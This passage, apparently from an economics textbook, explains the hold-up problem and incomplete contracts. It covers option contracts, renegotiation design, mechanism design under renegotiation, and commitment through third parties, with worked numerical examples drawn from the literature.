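A monopolist that can't commit to a high price loses profit, but more customers get the good. The freedom to revise terms does more damage when someone has to invest before trading. This is the hold-up problem, which the Alaskan cannery faced when its crew reopened their wages after the company had paid for the plant. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) gave the classic example of the dies Fisher Body used to stamp car bodies for General Motors. Dies made for one carmaker are worth little to another, so whoever has paid for them is in a weak position if the price is renegotiated. They and Oliver Williamson proposed mergers as a remedy, and Grossman and Hart (1986) used hold-up to help explain where one firm ends and another begins.

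The Fisher Body example is disputed. Itoh and Morita (2011) report in *Formal Contracts, Relational Contracts, and the Threat-Point Effect* that Coase found Fisher Body had repeatedly made location-specific investments for General Motors before the 1926 takeover. Whatever happened there, the theory is about when a contract can protect an investment that a court can't see.

### One investment under four contracts

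Suppose a seller can spend 8 to adapt a good to one buyer's needs, raising its value to her from 10 to 22. The good is worth nothing to anyone else, and the seller has no other costs. Adapting it is worthwhile because it adds 12 in value and costs 8.

The buyer can see whether the seller has adapted the good, but no court can verify it. The parties therefore can't write a contract that pays 15 for an adapted good and nothing otherwise. Their contract must be incomplete, meaning that it leaves out contingencies or actions that the parties may observe but a court cannot verify. Paying the seller 8 in advance wouldn't help, since the seller could keep the money and not adapt the good.

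Hoppe and Schmitz used these numbers in a laboratory experiment with people. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which AI agents played a game with the same structure. Both parties first decide whether to take part, and both get 0 if either declines. The table shows what happens under four arrangements if both take part, with the seller's payoff first. It assumes that a seller who can expect nothing better accepts a price of 0. The predictions about investment would be the same if the seller held out for slightly more.

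| Arrangement | Seller adapts | Seller doesn't adapt | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract: the buyer names a price | −8, 22 | 0, 10 | No investment |
| Fixed price of 15 | 7, 7 | 15, −5 | Buyer doesn't sign |
| Buyer's option at 15, with no later sale | 7, 7 | 0, 0 | Investment |
| Buyer's option at 15, or she names a new price | −8, 22 | 0, 10 | No investment |

Backward induction solves each game from the last move back. Without a contract, the buyer offers 0 for the good whether or not it is adapted, so adapting would cost the seller 8 and bring in nothing. With a fixed price, the seller gets 15 either way, so he doesn't spend 8 on adapting the good. The buyer would then pay 15 for a good worth 10 to her, so she refuses to sign. A fixed price below 10 would persuade her to sign, but the seller still wouldn't adapt the good.

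An option lets the buyer decide whether to pay 15 after seeing the good. She will pay for the adapted good, which is worth 22 to her, but not for the unadapted one, which is worth 10. The seller therefore spends 8 to adapt the good and earns 7. This depends on the rule that no later sale can take place. Without that rule, the buyer lets the option lapse and offers 0 for the adapted good, and the seller accepts because it has already spent the 8 and has no other customer.

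The rule protects the seller because a buyer who turned down an adapted good would lose a gain of 7. But once she had turned it down, both sides would be better off ignoring the rule and agreeing on a new price. Contract law lets them do this, as in the cases from the first section, though Schmitz notes in *Should Contractual Clauses that Forbid Renegotiation Always be Enforced?* (2005) that some researchers have proposed allowing contracts that can't be modified. Only one of the four arrangements produces investment, and it therefore needs a commitment not to renegotiate, which the law doesn't provide.

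### Contracts that put renegotiation to use

Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, showed that the parties' freedom to replace a contract with a new one severely limits what the contract can do. In their model, either party can refuse to trade, and the court can't tell which of them refused. As Fares (2011) explains, a party with no bargaining power therefore gets only what it would have had without trade, and its investment doesn't affect that amount.

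Several economists responded by designing contracts that assume the parties will renegotiate. Their remedies are easiest to see in a variant of the game. The good is now always worth 22 to the buyer, and producing it costs the seller 12, or nothing if it has spent 8 on better equipment. The net gains are the same as before, 10 without the investment and 14 with it. Without a contract, the buyer offers just enough to cover the seller's production cost. The buyer therefore gets any saving, so the seller doesn't invest.

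Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey (1994), in *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information*, proposed that the contract should control both the default outcome and the bargaining power in later bargaining. The default outcome is what happens under the existing contract if the parties fail to agree on a new one. They give all the bargaining power to one side.

In the variant, suppose the default is a sale at 15 and the buyer has all the bargaining power. If she asks for a lower price, the seller can refuse and insist on the default. The seller earns 3 without the investment and 7 with it, so it invests. When the parties don't know in advance how much the buyer will need, they can adjust the default quantity until the seller gains the right amount from lower costs. The buyer keeps everything above the seller's default payoff, so she also gets the full return on any investment of her own.

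Aghion and colleagues achieve this with ordinary clauses. Specific performance, a court order to do exactly what the contract requires, secures the default. Penalties for delay shift the bargaining power. In the standard model of bargaining, the parties take turns making offers, and delay hurts both. If one party has left a deposit that it gets back without interest once they agree, delay hurts that party more, so it has to accept worse terms.

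Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, found that the contract doesn't need to control the bargaining if the court can observe a little more. According to the University of Helsinki lecture notes *Nöldeke-Schmidt-model* (2005), the one change to Hart and Moore's assumptions is that the court can tell whether the seller refused to deliver or the buyer refused to accept. The contract can then give the seller an option to deliver, with a lower payment if it doesn't.

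The difference between the two payments determines how much the seller invests. If the difference is very large, the seller will always want to deliver. When the buyer turns out not to need the good, she has to pay the seller to give up a profitable delivery. The seller therefore profits from low costs even when it produces nothing, and it invests too much. If the difference is very small, the seller won't deliver under the contract. The buyer has to offer a new price, but she offers only enough to cover the seller's costs, so the seller has no reason to reduce them. At some difference between these extremes, the seller invests efficiently. The buyer keeps the rest of the gains from trade, so she invests efficiently too.

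### Balancing too much protection against too little

Both remedies leave one party with all the gains from renegotiation. In *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment*, Edlin and Reichelstein (1996) let the parties share the gains and used a simple contract for a fixed quantity at a fixed price.

Suppose the seller can invest to lower its cost per unit, and the buyer will need either 40 units or 100, with equal probability. A saving of 1 per unit is then worth 70 on average. The contract is for 70 units, and the parties split equally any gain from changing it.

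- If the buyer needs only 40 units, they agree to cancel the other 30. Under the contract, the saving would be worth 70 to the seller. It also reduces what the parties gain by cancelling 30 units, and the seller bears half of that reduction, or 15. The seller is left with 55, although the saving is really worth only 40.
- If the buyer needs 100 units, they agree on 30 more. The saving brings the seller 70 on the original units and half of the 30 on the extra ones. It gets 85, although the saving is worth 100.

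Edlin and Reichelstein call the excess of 15 in the first case a breach subsidy and the shortfall of 15 in the second a holdup tax. The two cancel out, so on average the seller gains exactly 70 and invests the right amount. Choosing the right quantity thus makes two known problems offset each other. Earlier writers on contract law, such as Steven Shavell and William Rogerson, had warned that the usual remedies for breach encourage too much investment, while economists writing about hold-up had warned of too little.

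The seller must be willing to enforce the contract in court. If it would lose money by delivering 70 units at the agreed price, the buyer can ignore the contract, and the hold-up problem returns. Edlin and Reichelstein therefore set the price high enough to make the seller willing to enforce, and use an up-front payment to divide the gains.

If both parties invest, their incentives depend on the remedy for breach. Under specific performance, a contract for the expected quantity can give both the right incentives, provided they split the gains in constant proportions and their costs and valuations satisfy a further technical condition. Courts more commonly award expectation damages, which give the victim of a breach the profit that performance would have brought. Such damages generally can't give both parties the right incentives, because the one who breaks the contract gets no breach subsidy.

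### When the investment benefits the partner

In all these examples, the seller invests to cut its own costs. Che and Hausch (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, call such investments selfish, because they directly benefit the investor. An investment that directly benefits the partner, such as adapting a good to a buyer's needs, is cooperative. Che and Hausch proved that if an investment is cooperative and the parties can't commit not to renegotiate, a contract may be no better for them than leaving everything to bargaining after the investment.

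To see why, suppose the good can be divided, and a contract guarantees the sale of part of it for a fixed payment. After the investment, the parties agree to trade the rest and split the gain from that trade equally. The table shows the seller's gain from the investment before subtracting its cost of 8.

| Part of the good guaranteed by contract | Investment raises the buyer's value by 12 | Investment cuts the seller's cost by 12 |
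|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| Half | 3 | 9 |
| All | 0 | 12 |

When the investment is selfish, a larger guaranteed sale gives the seller more of the cost saving, whatever happens in the bargaining. When it is cooperative, the guaranteed payment is the same whether or not the seller has invested, so the seller earns a return only through the part still open to bargaining, which a guarantee makes smaller. The seller therefore does best with no contract, but even then it gets only 6 from an investment that costs 8, and it would need two thirds of the bargaining power to break even. In Che and Hausch's model, more elaborate contracts, in which the parties report to the court what they have seen, don't help either.

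Cooperative investments are common. Itoh and Morita describe Japanese car suppliers that design parts to suit one manufacturer. Jeffrey Dyer found that, among carmakers' partner suppliers in Japan, about 31% of capital equipment was valuable only to a particular manufacturer. Suppliers and manufacturers regularly negotiate the prices of these parts instead of fixing them in advance in formal contracts. Suppliers that do well get better assignments later.

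Some investments are partly selfish and partly cooperative. In *Contract Renegotiation in Agency Problems*, Edlin and Hermalin consider an agent who improves an asset that is worth more to the principal. The improvement may also make the asset more valuable to the agent, who can then negotiate better terms by threatening to keep it. They show that options lead to efficient investment if this effect outweighs the principal's ability to hold up the agent. Otherwise, efficiency is difficult and often impossible to achieve. The original game has no such effect, because the good is worthless to the seller whether or not it is adapted.

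### Who completes the trade

Joel Watson and his co-authors question how Che and Hausch model trade. In many models of hold-up, the court in effect carries out the trade, using the parties' reports to decide what happens. In practice, somebody has to deliver or install the good. Buzard and Watson (2009) show in *Contract, Renegotiation, and Hold Up* that models without this individual action exclude useful contracts. For example, a buyer who chooses to install a good at a price of 15 reveals that it is worth at least that much to her, even though the court can't measure its value.

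Watson and Wignall (2010), in *Hold-Up and Durable Trading Opportunities*, give the example of a public-relations firm that designs a logo for a health-care provider. A court can't judge how many patients the logo would attract, but it can check whether the logo is on the provider's website. The contract can therefore make payment depend on whether the provider uses it.

With the numbers from the original game, suppose the buyer has one chance to install the good and owes 15 if she does. The parties have equal bargaining power and can renegotiate until that moment but not afterwards. If the seller has adapted the good, the buyer may ask for a discount, but the seller can refuse because she would rather pay 15 than lose a good worth 22. The seller then earns 7. If the seller hasn't adapted the good, the buyer won't pay 15, so they agree to trade at 5. The seller prefers 7 to 5 and therefore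 invests, even though the contract is open to renegotiation and the investment is purely cooperative.

The result changes if the seller completes the trade. Watson and Wignall's example is an advertising agency that designs an advertisement and then puts it up on one of its own billboards. If the contract pays anything for putting it up, the agency will do so whether the design is good or bad. If the contract pays nothing, the parties have to bargain over the value of the design, and the agency gets only its share. In the original game that share is again 6, too little to cover the cost of 8. Buzard and Watson conclude that contracts can solve the hold-up problem for cooperative investments when one party invests and the other completes the trade, but generally not when the same party does both.

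The buyer also completes the trade under the renegotiable option, but that contract fails because she can let the option lapse and then still get the good by making an offer. Under the logo contract, walking away would cost her 7, so the seller has no reason to believe that she will.

### Options that never expire

Most trades have no final deadline. In *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments*, Evans (2005) assumes that the seller can delay production, and the buyer can delay accepting the good, for as long as they keep negotiating. Evans uses this possibility of delay to restore efficient investment, even when each party's investment benefits the other.

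Evans's contract gives one party the authority to set the terms of trade after both have invested, and gives the other an option, which never expires, to trade on those terms. Evans compares this to an employment contract, in which one side gives instructions and the other can strike for better terms. The bargaining has more than one equilibrium. In one, the parties trade on the terms the first party has set. In another, the second party declines and holds out for a new contract. Which equilibrium they play can depend on whether each of them invested and whether the first party set reasonable terms, so both have a reason to invest and the first party has a reason to set reasonable terms. In some cases one party must also leave a deposit as a guarantee.

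Watson and Wignall find two equilibria in a simpler model. Suppose the buyer in the original game has an option at 15 that never expires, the seller has adapted the good, and the two have equal bargaining power.

- If both expect the buyer to exercise the option when the seller refuses a discount, the seller refuses. She pays 15, and the seller earns 7.
- If both expect her to hold out until they split the value of 22 equally, she would rather wait for a gain of 11 than take 7 now, provided her discount factor is above about 0.64. The seller then agrees to 11 immediately and earns 3.

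A seller that doesn't adapt the good can expect to earn 5, so it invests only if it expects the first equilibrium. The two equilibria correspond to opposing views. In a later paper, Nöldeke and Schmidt argued that suitable options encourage investment even when trade can happen at any time, while Edlin and Hermalin argued that the buyer can in effect let the option expire and bargain from scratch. Watson and Wignall show that both outcomes are possible under the same contract, and that a contract whose terms change over time can leave only the one that encourages investment.

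Che and Hausch's result depends on the assumption that bargaining divides the gains the same way whatever happened earlier. Evans instead assumes that people treat a partner who kept an agreement differently from one who didn't. The parties wouldn't both want to abandon such an arrangement, because the seller prefers a price of 15 and the buyer prefers 11. Evans also cites evidence that customers, employees and experimental subjects take sunk costs into account when they bargain. This evidence supports the idea that history matters, but it doesn't establish that the parties will settle on the equilibrium that rewards investment.

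### Contracts combined with promises

Itoh and Morita instead assume that the same buyer and seller trade repeatedly. The buyer can then promise a bonus for an investment that no court can verify, and she may pay it to keep the relationship going. A formal contract can make this promise easier to keep if adapting the good to the buyer lowers its value to other customers, as when a seller prints a company's logo on pens.

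Suppose an unadapted good would sell for 12 elsewhere and an adapted one for only 9. To cover the seller's investment, the buyer must promise to pay 12 + 8 = 20 for an adapted good. Without a formal contract, she could break her promise after the investment and pay 9, saving 11. If a contract fixes the price at 12 and she promises a bonus of 8 on top, breaking the promise saves her only 8. The fixed price would not produce any investment on its own, but it makes her promise credible with less future business at stake.

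The remaining 8 still depends on the seller's willingness to punish her. If the seller can punish her only by ceasing to deal with her, which would hurt them both, the threat is open to the same objection as grim trigger.

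## Theorems on mechanism design: rules whose outcomes can be renegotiated

In the hold-up example from the previous section, a seller can spend 8 to raise a good's value to one buyer from 10 to 22. Both parties can see whether the seller has adapted the good, but a court can't. One way around this is to ask both parties and let the price depend on their answers. A mechanism is a set of rules that maps the parties' messages to an outcome.

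Suppose the contract requires the buyer and the seller to report, at the same time, whether the good is adapted. If both say yes, they trade at 20. If both say no, they trade at 8. If they disagree, they don't trade and nobody pays anything. Honest reports give the seller 20 and the buyer 2 when the good is adapted, and 8 and 2 when it isn't. In either case, a party who lies alone gets 0. Adapting the good costs the seller 8 and raises the seller's income by 12, so the seller does it.

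The outcome after a disagreement has to be bad for both parties because the court knows that one of them lied but not which one. If the seller says the good is adapted and the buyer says it isn't, either could be lying. With three witnesses, the court could compare their reports and pick out the liar.

Even without renegotiation, this mechanism also has a bad equilibrium. If the good is adapted but both parties say it isn't, neither gains by changing their report alone. As Maskin and Sjöström explain in *Implementation Theory*, a mechanism solves the designer's problem only if its equilibrium outcomes are exactly the desired ones. Mechanisms in which the parties speak in turn can eliminate the bad equilibrium, but they have a weakness of their own.

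### Undoing the punishment

After a disagreement, the buyer still wants the good and the seller has no use for it, so they would both gain by trading. If they split the gain equally, each gets 11 when the good is adapted and 5 when it isn't. The buyer would then deny that an adapted good is adapted, because she gets 11 by lying and only 2 by telling the truth.

In *Implementation and Renegotiation*, Maskin and Moore (1999) concluded that a designer must replace every outcome with whatever the parties would renegotiate it to. They write h(a, θ) for the final outcome when the mechanism prescribes a and the state of the world is θ. They assume that the parties can predict h, that renegotiation leaves no joint gain unused, and that it makes nobody worse off than a would. The mechanism must achieve its goal after h is applied to all its outcomes, including those that honest parties never reach.

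To see how restrictive this is, let the designer prescribe anything at all for the case where the seller says yes and the buyer says no. Two conditions apply to the seller's final payoff in that case:

- If the good is adapted, the payoff must be at least as high as the honest price for an adapted good. Otherwise the buyer would gain by lying.
- If the good isn't adapted, the payoff must be no higher than the honest price for an unadapted good. Otherwise the seller would gain by lying.

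The contract has to prescribe the same terms in both situations, so only renegotiation can make the seller's payoff differ between them. If the contract prescribes no trade and a payment of t, the seller ends up with t + 11 or t + 5, a difference of 6. If it prescribes a sale at a fixed price, there is nothing left to renegotiate and the difference is 0. A lottery between the two gives a difference between 0 and 6. The two honest prices can therefore differ by at most 6, so no mechanism can make it worthwhile for the seller to spend 8. With equal bargaining power, a seller can recover at most half of the benefit its investment brings the buyer. Che and Hausch's result about cooperative investments reflects the same limit.

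Whether a mechanism works also depends on which outcome the parties would renegotiate to. In another of Maskin and Moore's examples, one person chooses between outcomes a and b, and the designer wants a in the first state and b in the second. In the first state, b is bad for both parties. The mechanism still works if they would replace b with a, but if they would replace it with a third outcome that the chooser prefers to a, she will choose b to get that outcome.

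### When simple contracts are enough

In *The Mirrlees Approach to Mechanism Design with Renegotiation*, Segal and Whinston (2002) found a way to calculate such limits without comparing every pair of states. They adapted a method James Mirrlees used to study income tax, and examined how each party's payoff changes when the state changes slightly.

Suppose the buyer's value v can lie anywhere from 10 to 22, and the parties' reports lead to a guaranteed sale of a fraction q of the good. They then bargain over the rest, which is worth (1 − q)v, and the seller gets half of that. If v rises slightly, the seller's payoff rises by (1 − q)/2 times the increase. Any change in the parties' reports has almost no further effect. Each was already making the best report, and since renegotiation leaves no gains from trade unrealized, one party can gain from a new report only at the other's expense. The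 seller's payoff therefore rises at a rate between 0 and 1/2, and by at most 6 as v goes from 10 to 22.

A contract that fixes q in advance and requires no messages can produce any increase between 0 and 6, so in this example a mechanism with messages gives the seller no incentive that a simpler contract couldn't. Segal and Whinston used the method to find conditions under which the parties need only a fixed contract or an option contract, in which only one party sends a message.

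These calculations assume that the court carries out the trade. Buzard and Watson showed that this assumption leaves out some useful contracts. Serrano (2004), in *On Watson's Non-Forcing Contracts and Renegotiation*, had objected to an earlier version of this argument. He found that contracts which go beyond Maskin and Moore's limits also have undesirable equilibria, so they work only if the parties settle on the right one.

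### Delay as a punishment

Disagreements over a contract also take time to resolve. *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences* (Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1992) showed that this delay can allow many mechanisms to work even when their outcomes can be renegotiated.

In one of their examples, a seller must spend 1.2 to produce a good before anyone knows whether the buyer will value it at 1 or 2. Each value is equally likely, and the buyer can refuse to trade at a loss. A fixed price that she will always accept is at most 1, which doesn't cover the cost. Charging 0.9 when she values the good at 1 and 1.7 when she values it at 2 would bring in 1.3 on average, which covers the cost, but the buyer then has to admit when her value is 2.

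If the contract can impose a permanent end to trade, many such price rules are possible. The price need only lie strictly between the two parties' valuations and never fall when either valuation rises. If the parties immediately renegotiate any inefficient outcome, only a constant price is possible. Because trade then always occurs, the seller wants a high price and the buyer a low one, whatever the good is worth to them. They therefore play the mechanism the same way in every state.

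This is stricter than Maskin and Moore's test, under which the price could still vary with the buyer's value because the parties split that value when they bargained. Rubinstein and Wolinsky reply that one could write that bargaining into the contract as part of the mechanism. Any threat of delay in the bargaining would then be open to renegotiation too.

They then assume that renegotiating takes at least one period. A contract passes their new test if the parties never reach a point where both would prefer some deal one period later to carrying on. In the example, their mechanism works roughly like this:

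1. The buyer states her value. The seller can accept the statement, in which case the price is 0.9 or 1.7, or challenge it.
2. After a challenge, the two bargain. In each period the buyer makes an offer, and the seller can accept it or reply with an offer of its own.
3. For a long time, the seller's offers must be above the value that the buyer stated. After that, it can offer anything.

If the buyer values the good at 2 but says 1, the seller can challenge and hold out for 2. The buyer accepts at once and pays more than the 1.7 she would have paid if she had told the truth. If she does value it at 1 and the seller challenges, the seller can't make an offer she would accept until the restriction ends. Rather than wait, the seller immediately takes a very low price. If the restriction lasts 30 periods after the first and the seller's discount factor is 0.9, that price is about 0.04, so the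 seller never challenges an honest statement.

The threat of a long delay serves as the punishment, but the delay never happens because the parties agree at the start of the bargaining. Even after a pointless offer, they expect to agree in the next period, which is as soon as they could renegotiate. If they could renegotiate faster than the contract moves from one period to the next, or if every step had to be fully efficient, only constant prices would again survive.

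### Goods that nobody can describe in advance

*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) questions a common justification for studying simple contracts, that the parties can't foresee or describe every contingency. Models of investment assume that the parties can estimate their gains from investing, even if they can't say which goods they will eventually trade. The parties could therefore write a contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

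In Maskin and Tirole's simplest mechanism, one party later lists the possible actions and their value to each party. The other party can accept the list or challenge it. To test a claim that an action is worth 7 to the first party, the challenger can offer the first party a choice between the action and slightly more than 7 in money. If the first party chooses the action, the claim was too low. The challenger can also offer slightly less than 7, and if the first party takes the money, the claim was too high. Large fines deter both false lists and false challenges. Maskin and Tirole proved that under fairly general conditions, the inability to describe contingencies does not make the parties worse off. A modified version requires the parties to describe only one action unless somebody objects.

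There are exceptions. Suppose a worker's product turns out blue if he works hard and red if he doesn't, and the colour doesn't otherwise matter. If the parties could foresee this, they could pay him for blue products and spare him any risk. If they couldn't, questioning them later wouldn't help, because the colour doesn't affect what either of them wants.

The theorem also requires a commitment not to renegotiate. Maskin and Tirole thought that rational parties should be able to make one, for example by agreeing that whichever of them produces evidence of a second contract will be paid a large penalty, which would tempt each to inform on the other. Oliver Hart pointed out to them that the parties might avoid such a clause by trading through a middleman.

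Segal (1999), in *Complexity and Renegotiation*, assumed that the parties can't make this commitment and might trade any of many goods. Hart and Moore (1998), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, used a similar model to reply to Maskin and Tirole. In the previous section's variant, the seller could spend 8 on equipment to cut the production cost from 12 to nothing. A contract to deliver the good, worth 22 to the buyer, at a price of 15 led the seller to invest. But the parties had to describe in advance the one good the buyer would need, which is difficult when there are many possible goods.

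Suppose they can't, and the contract instead lets the buyer name any good at a price of 15. One of the other goods is a luxury version that costs 20 to make and is worth 20 to her. If she names it, the seller stands to lose 5, and the two renegotiate to the good she really needs. Renegotiating gains them a total of 22 if the seller has invested and 10 if it hasn't. If they split this gain equally, the buyer ends up with 16 or 10, compared with 7 if she had named the right good. The seller ends up with 6 or 0, so investing raises its payoff by 6, the same as with no contract.

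Letting the seller choose doesn't help either. It would name a worthless good that costs nothing to make, and would again gain only 6 by investing. A cleverer mechanism can do better when there are few possible goods, but Segal proved that as the number of goods grows, the advantage of even the best mechanism over no contract shrinks towards zero.

Lyon and Rasmusen (2001), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation in Complex Environments*, noticed that this result relies on a kind of extortion. The buyer threatens to order the luxury version, which would hurt her as well as the seller, since she would get 5 from it and 7 from the right good. If she can still name the right good when the talks fail, the seller can ignore the threat, and the buyer's option leads to efficient investment however many goods there are. Evans's contracts, which rely on open-ended bargaining, also work in Segal's setting.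 The case for incomplete contracts therefore depends on how the parties bargain as well as on how many goods there are.

### Fines and lotteries

Maskin and Tirole's further answer concerns the punishment itself. Two people who split a fixed total can't both be punished unless some of the money leaves the relationship or they dislike risk.

A mechanism from Maskin and Moore applies to the earlier example of the seller who can adapt a good. The seller says whether the good is adapted. If the seller says no, the price is 10. If the seller says yes, the buyer can either agree and pay 22, or challenge. With these numbers, a buyer who challenges pays 14 to a third party and then bargains with the seller over the good.

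| | Buyer agrees | Buyer challenges |
|---|---|---|
| **Good is adapted** | 22, 0 | 11, −3 |
| **Good isn't adapted** | 22, −12 | 5, −9 |

The table shows the payoffs when the seller has said yes, with the seller's payoff first and before the cost of investing. The buyer challenges only if the seller has lied, and a seller that lies gets 5 instead of the 10 it would get by being honest. Adapting the good therefore raises the seller's income from 10 to 22, so the seller invests. The third party doesn't need to know anything about the good.

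But the buyer and the seller would both rather share the 14 than give it to the third party. The third party might also collude with one of them. If it secretly passed 10 of the 14 to a seller that had lied, the seller would end up with 15 without investing, more than the 14 it keeps after investing honestly. Maskin and Moore left open whether a contract can rule out such collusion.

A lottery can replace the payment to a third party. Instead of paying 14, a challenger has to bet a large sum against the seller on a coin toss. If both dislike risk, the bet makes both worse off, yet the money stays between them. Maskin and Tirole proved that even slight risk aversion restores their result, provided that the stakes are unlimited. The stakes may have to be much larger than the value of the good, which is at most 22 here. For a buyer who has 1,000 and whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth,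 a coin toss for about 167 is as bad as losing 14.

The parties would also want to call off the lottery before it was drawn, so the draw must be instantaneous. Hart suggested that one party might buy insurance against the outcome. Maskin and Tirole replied that the parties could prevent this by keeping the details of the randomising device secret. In a footnote to their joint paper, Maskin and Moore say they disagree about whether such lotteries are practicable.

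Segal assumes that the parties are risk-neutral, as do Hart and Moore, so lotteries can't punish anyone in their models. The theorems on the two sides are compatible, and the dispute is about which assumptions fit real contracts. Maskin and Tirole's assumption about preferences is more realistic, since most people dislike risk. But their remedy requires people to make enormous bets and never cancel them, which seems no easier than promising not to renegotiate. Maskin and Tirole call renegotiation important and pervasive, and say economists still lack a theory of why rational parties would allow it.

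### Small doubts

Mechanisms in which the parties speak in turn also assume that both know the state exactly and that each knows the other knows it. Aghion, Fudenberg, Holden and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, showed that arbitrarily small departures from this assumption can make these mechanisms fail.

Suppose the seller in the last example falsely says that the good is adapted. A buyer who is certain that it isn't will challenge. But if she might have misjudged it, and she expects sellers to be honest, the seller's statement is evidence that she is wrong. If she thinks the mistake is more likely hers, she will pay 22, which gives the seller a reason to lie. She can react this way even if mistakes are extremely rare, because a disagreement means somebody has probably made one.

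These mechanisms are vulnerable because they remove the bad equilibria. Maskin had shown that if the parties report only once and simultaneously, all the equilibria can be good only if the goal is monotonic. A goal is monotonic if an outcome that is right in one state is also right in any other state where it hasn't fallen in anyone's ranking. Charging 10 for an unadapted good and more for an adapted one isn't monotonic, because adapting the good only makes buying it at 10 more attractive to the buyer. Reporting in turn avoids this requirement when information is perfect. But Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues proved that for any such mechanism with a goal that isn't monotonic, some arbitrarily small doubts create a bad equilibrium. This weakens Maskin and Tirole's case even if the parties can commit not to renegotiate. Experimenters have since tested in the laboratory whether people reason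 in this way.

### When each party has private information

When the parties have different information, it is harder to tell whether they would all agree to change the rules. A proposal to change them also gives the others evidence about the proposer, much as a seller's eagerness makes buyers doubt a used car. Holmström and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, called a decision rule durable if the members of a group, each knowing only their own information, would never vote unanimously to replace it. They found that a rule may not be durable even if no other workable rule is better for every member, whatever that member privately knows, and that some durable rules are inefficient.

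Neeman and Pavlov (2013), in *Ex Post Renegotiation-Proof Mechanism Design*, studied renegotiation after a mechanism has produced its outcome. Maskin and Moore assume the designer knows how the parties will bargain, but Neeman and Pavlov looked for mechanisms that work however the parties bargain.

Renegotiation-proofness is a demanding requirement. Suppose two people can pay each other and their private information is independent. When they renegotiate, a person who lied might get the whole gain from undoing the waste her lie caused. The total payoff is then the same as if she had been honest, so she profits from any lie that leaves the other person with less. To prevent this, the rule must ensure that no lie reduces the other person's average payoff. Since any report could be true in one case and false in another, that average can't depend on her report at all.

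If a good is always worth more to the buyer than to the seller, a fixed price passes this test, because the seller gets the same amount whatever the buyer says. A contract fails if it charges a high price for certain delivery and a low price for a small chance of delivery. A buyer with a high value could claim to have a low one and then, if she didn't get the good, bargain for it.

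## Theorems on third parties and program code: can commitments be put beyond revision?

Several of the contracts and mechanisms in the last two sections would work if the parties could bind themselves never to renegotiate. A promise to each other isn't enough, because each can release the other from it. But they could bring in an outsider who must agree to any change, or leave enforcement to a computer program that neither can stop.

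### Paying for a credible threat

Suppose player 1 has 4 to divide and can offer player 2 either 1 or 3. If she refuses, both get nothing. She would accept even 1, so he offers 1. To do better, she first signs a contract that makes her pay a friend 2 if she accepts the low offer. Accepting it would then leave her with −1, so she would refuse. If player 1 has seen the contract and knows that it is final, he offers 3, and the friend never receives any money. A player can commit in the same way by giving an agent irreversible instructions. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives salespeople, lawyers and sports agents as examples of agents people use strategically.

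If the contract is secret, player 1 may assume that it doesn't exist and offer 1, and player 2 then has no reason to sign it. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether secret contracts with agents can work as commitments. Such contracts add no new Nash equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems of motivating the agent and sharing risk, and that the agent and the principal have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thought that these conditions typically fail. When they fail, terms that the principal wrote only to motivate the agent may also commit the agent in dealings with others. For example, a rival who can't see a manager's contract may still be sure that it rewards sales, because the owner has no other way to make the manager work.

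Even when Katz's conditions hold, a secret contract can matter if the players move in turn. In the original game, it is a Nash equilibrium for player 1 to offer 3 because player 2 threatens to refuse 1, but this equilibrium is not subgame-perfect. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) reports that later work showed secret contracts can support any such outcome, provided nobody can renegotiate them. Player 1 may therefore offer 3 because he believes there is a contract, and player 2 may sign one because doing so does not lower her payoff.

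Renegotiation undermines the contract more than secrecy does. If player 1 offers only 1, the friend gets nothing when player 2 refuses, so he will take 0.5 to waive the penalty. Player 2 then accepts the offer and keeps the other 0.5. Player 1 foresees this and offers 1. Any contract of this type fails in the same way, because it can change the game only by making player 2 do something that lowers her joint payoff with the friend. If they can renegotiate freely, they will always cancel the contract when the time comes.

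### An outsider who can't see the whole game

Private information can hinder renegotiation. As Gerratana and Koçkesen explain, Dewatripont (1988) modelled a firm that signs a contract with its labour union to keep a competitor out of the market. If the competitor enters anyway, the union can propose new terms, but by then the firm has learned something about its own prospects that the union doesn't know. The contract can deter entry even though the parties are free to renegotiate it.

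Gerratana and Koçkesen consider a different obstacle, that the outsider may not see what the other player did. Suppose the friend can see whether player 2 accepts an offer, but not its size. This time he promises to pay her 2 if she refuses. She will then refuse an offer of 1 but accept an offer of 3. Player 1 therefore offers 3, and the friend pays nothing.

If player 1 offers 1 anyway, player 2 and the friend would both gain from a new deal. For example, he could pay her 1.5 to accept, which would give her 2.5 and save him 0.5. But she would also want the 1.5 if the offer were 3, which she would have accepted without it. The friend can't tell which offer she received. If he suspects it was 3, he turns her down, and her threat to refuse 1 remains credible.

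The friend's ignorance of player 1's choice doesn't prevent renegotiation if player 2 threatens to do the same thing whatever player 1 does. Suppose player 1 picks one of two restaurants, and player 2 wants to commit to going to her favourite even if he picks the other. Joining him at the other one is worth 1 to her, and eating alone is worth nothing. Any contract that always sends her to her favourite gives the friend the same payment whichever restaurant player 1 picks. If player 1 picks the other restaurant, she can offer the friend 0.5 more than that payment to cancel the contract, and he will agree without knowing where player 1 went.

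Hidden moves can also help a firm that moves second. In the Cournot duopoly from the section on repeated games, the price is 2 minus total output and production is free. If firm 1 chooses its output first, it produces 1, firm 2 responds with 1/2, and they earn 1/2 and 1/4. Firm 2 would like to threaten to produce more than 1/2 if firm 1 produces 1. Gerratana and Koçkesen's results imply that a contract with a lender who sees only firm 2's output can make this threat credible. Firm 2 can then earn up to 4/9, which is what it would earn if both firms chose at the same time.

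These commitments depend on the outsider not knowing what player 2 was offered. Player 2 would gladly show the outsider the low offer, and if she could prove what it was, they would renegotiate and the threat would no longer be credible.

### Penalties that nobody can waive

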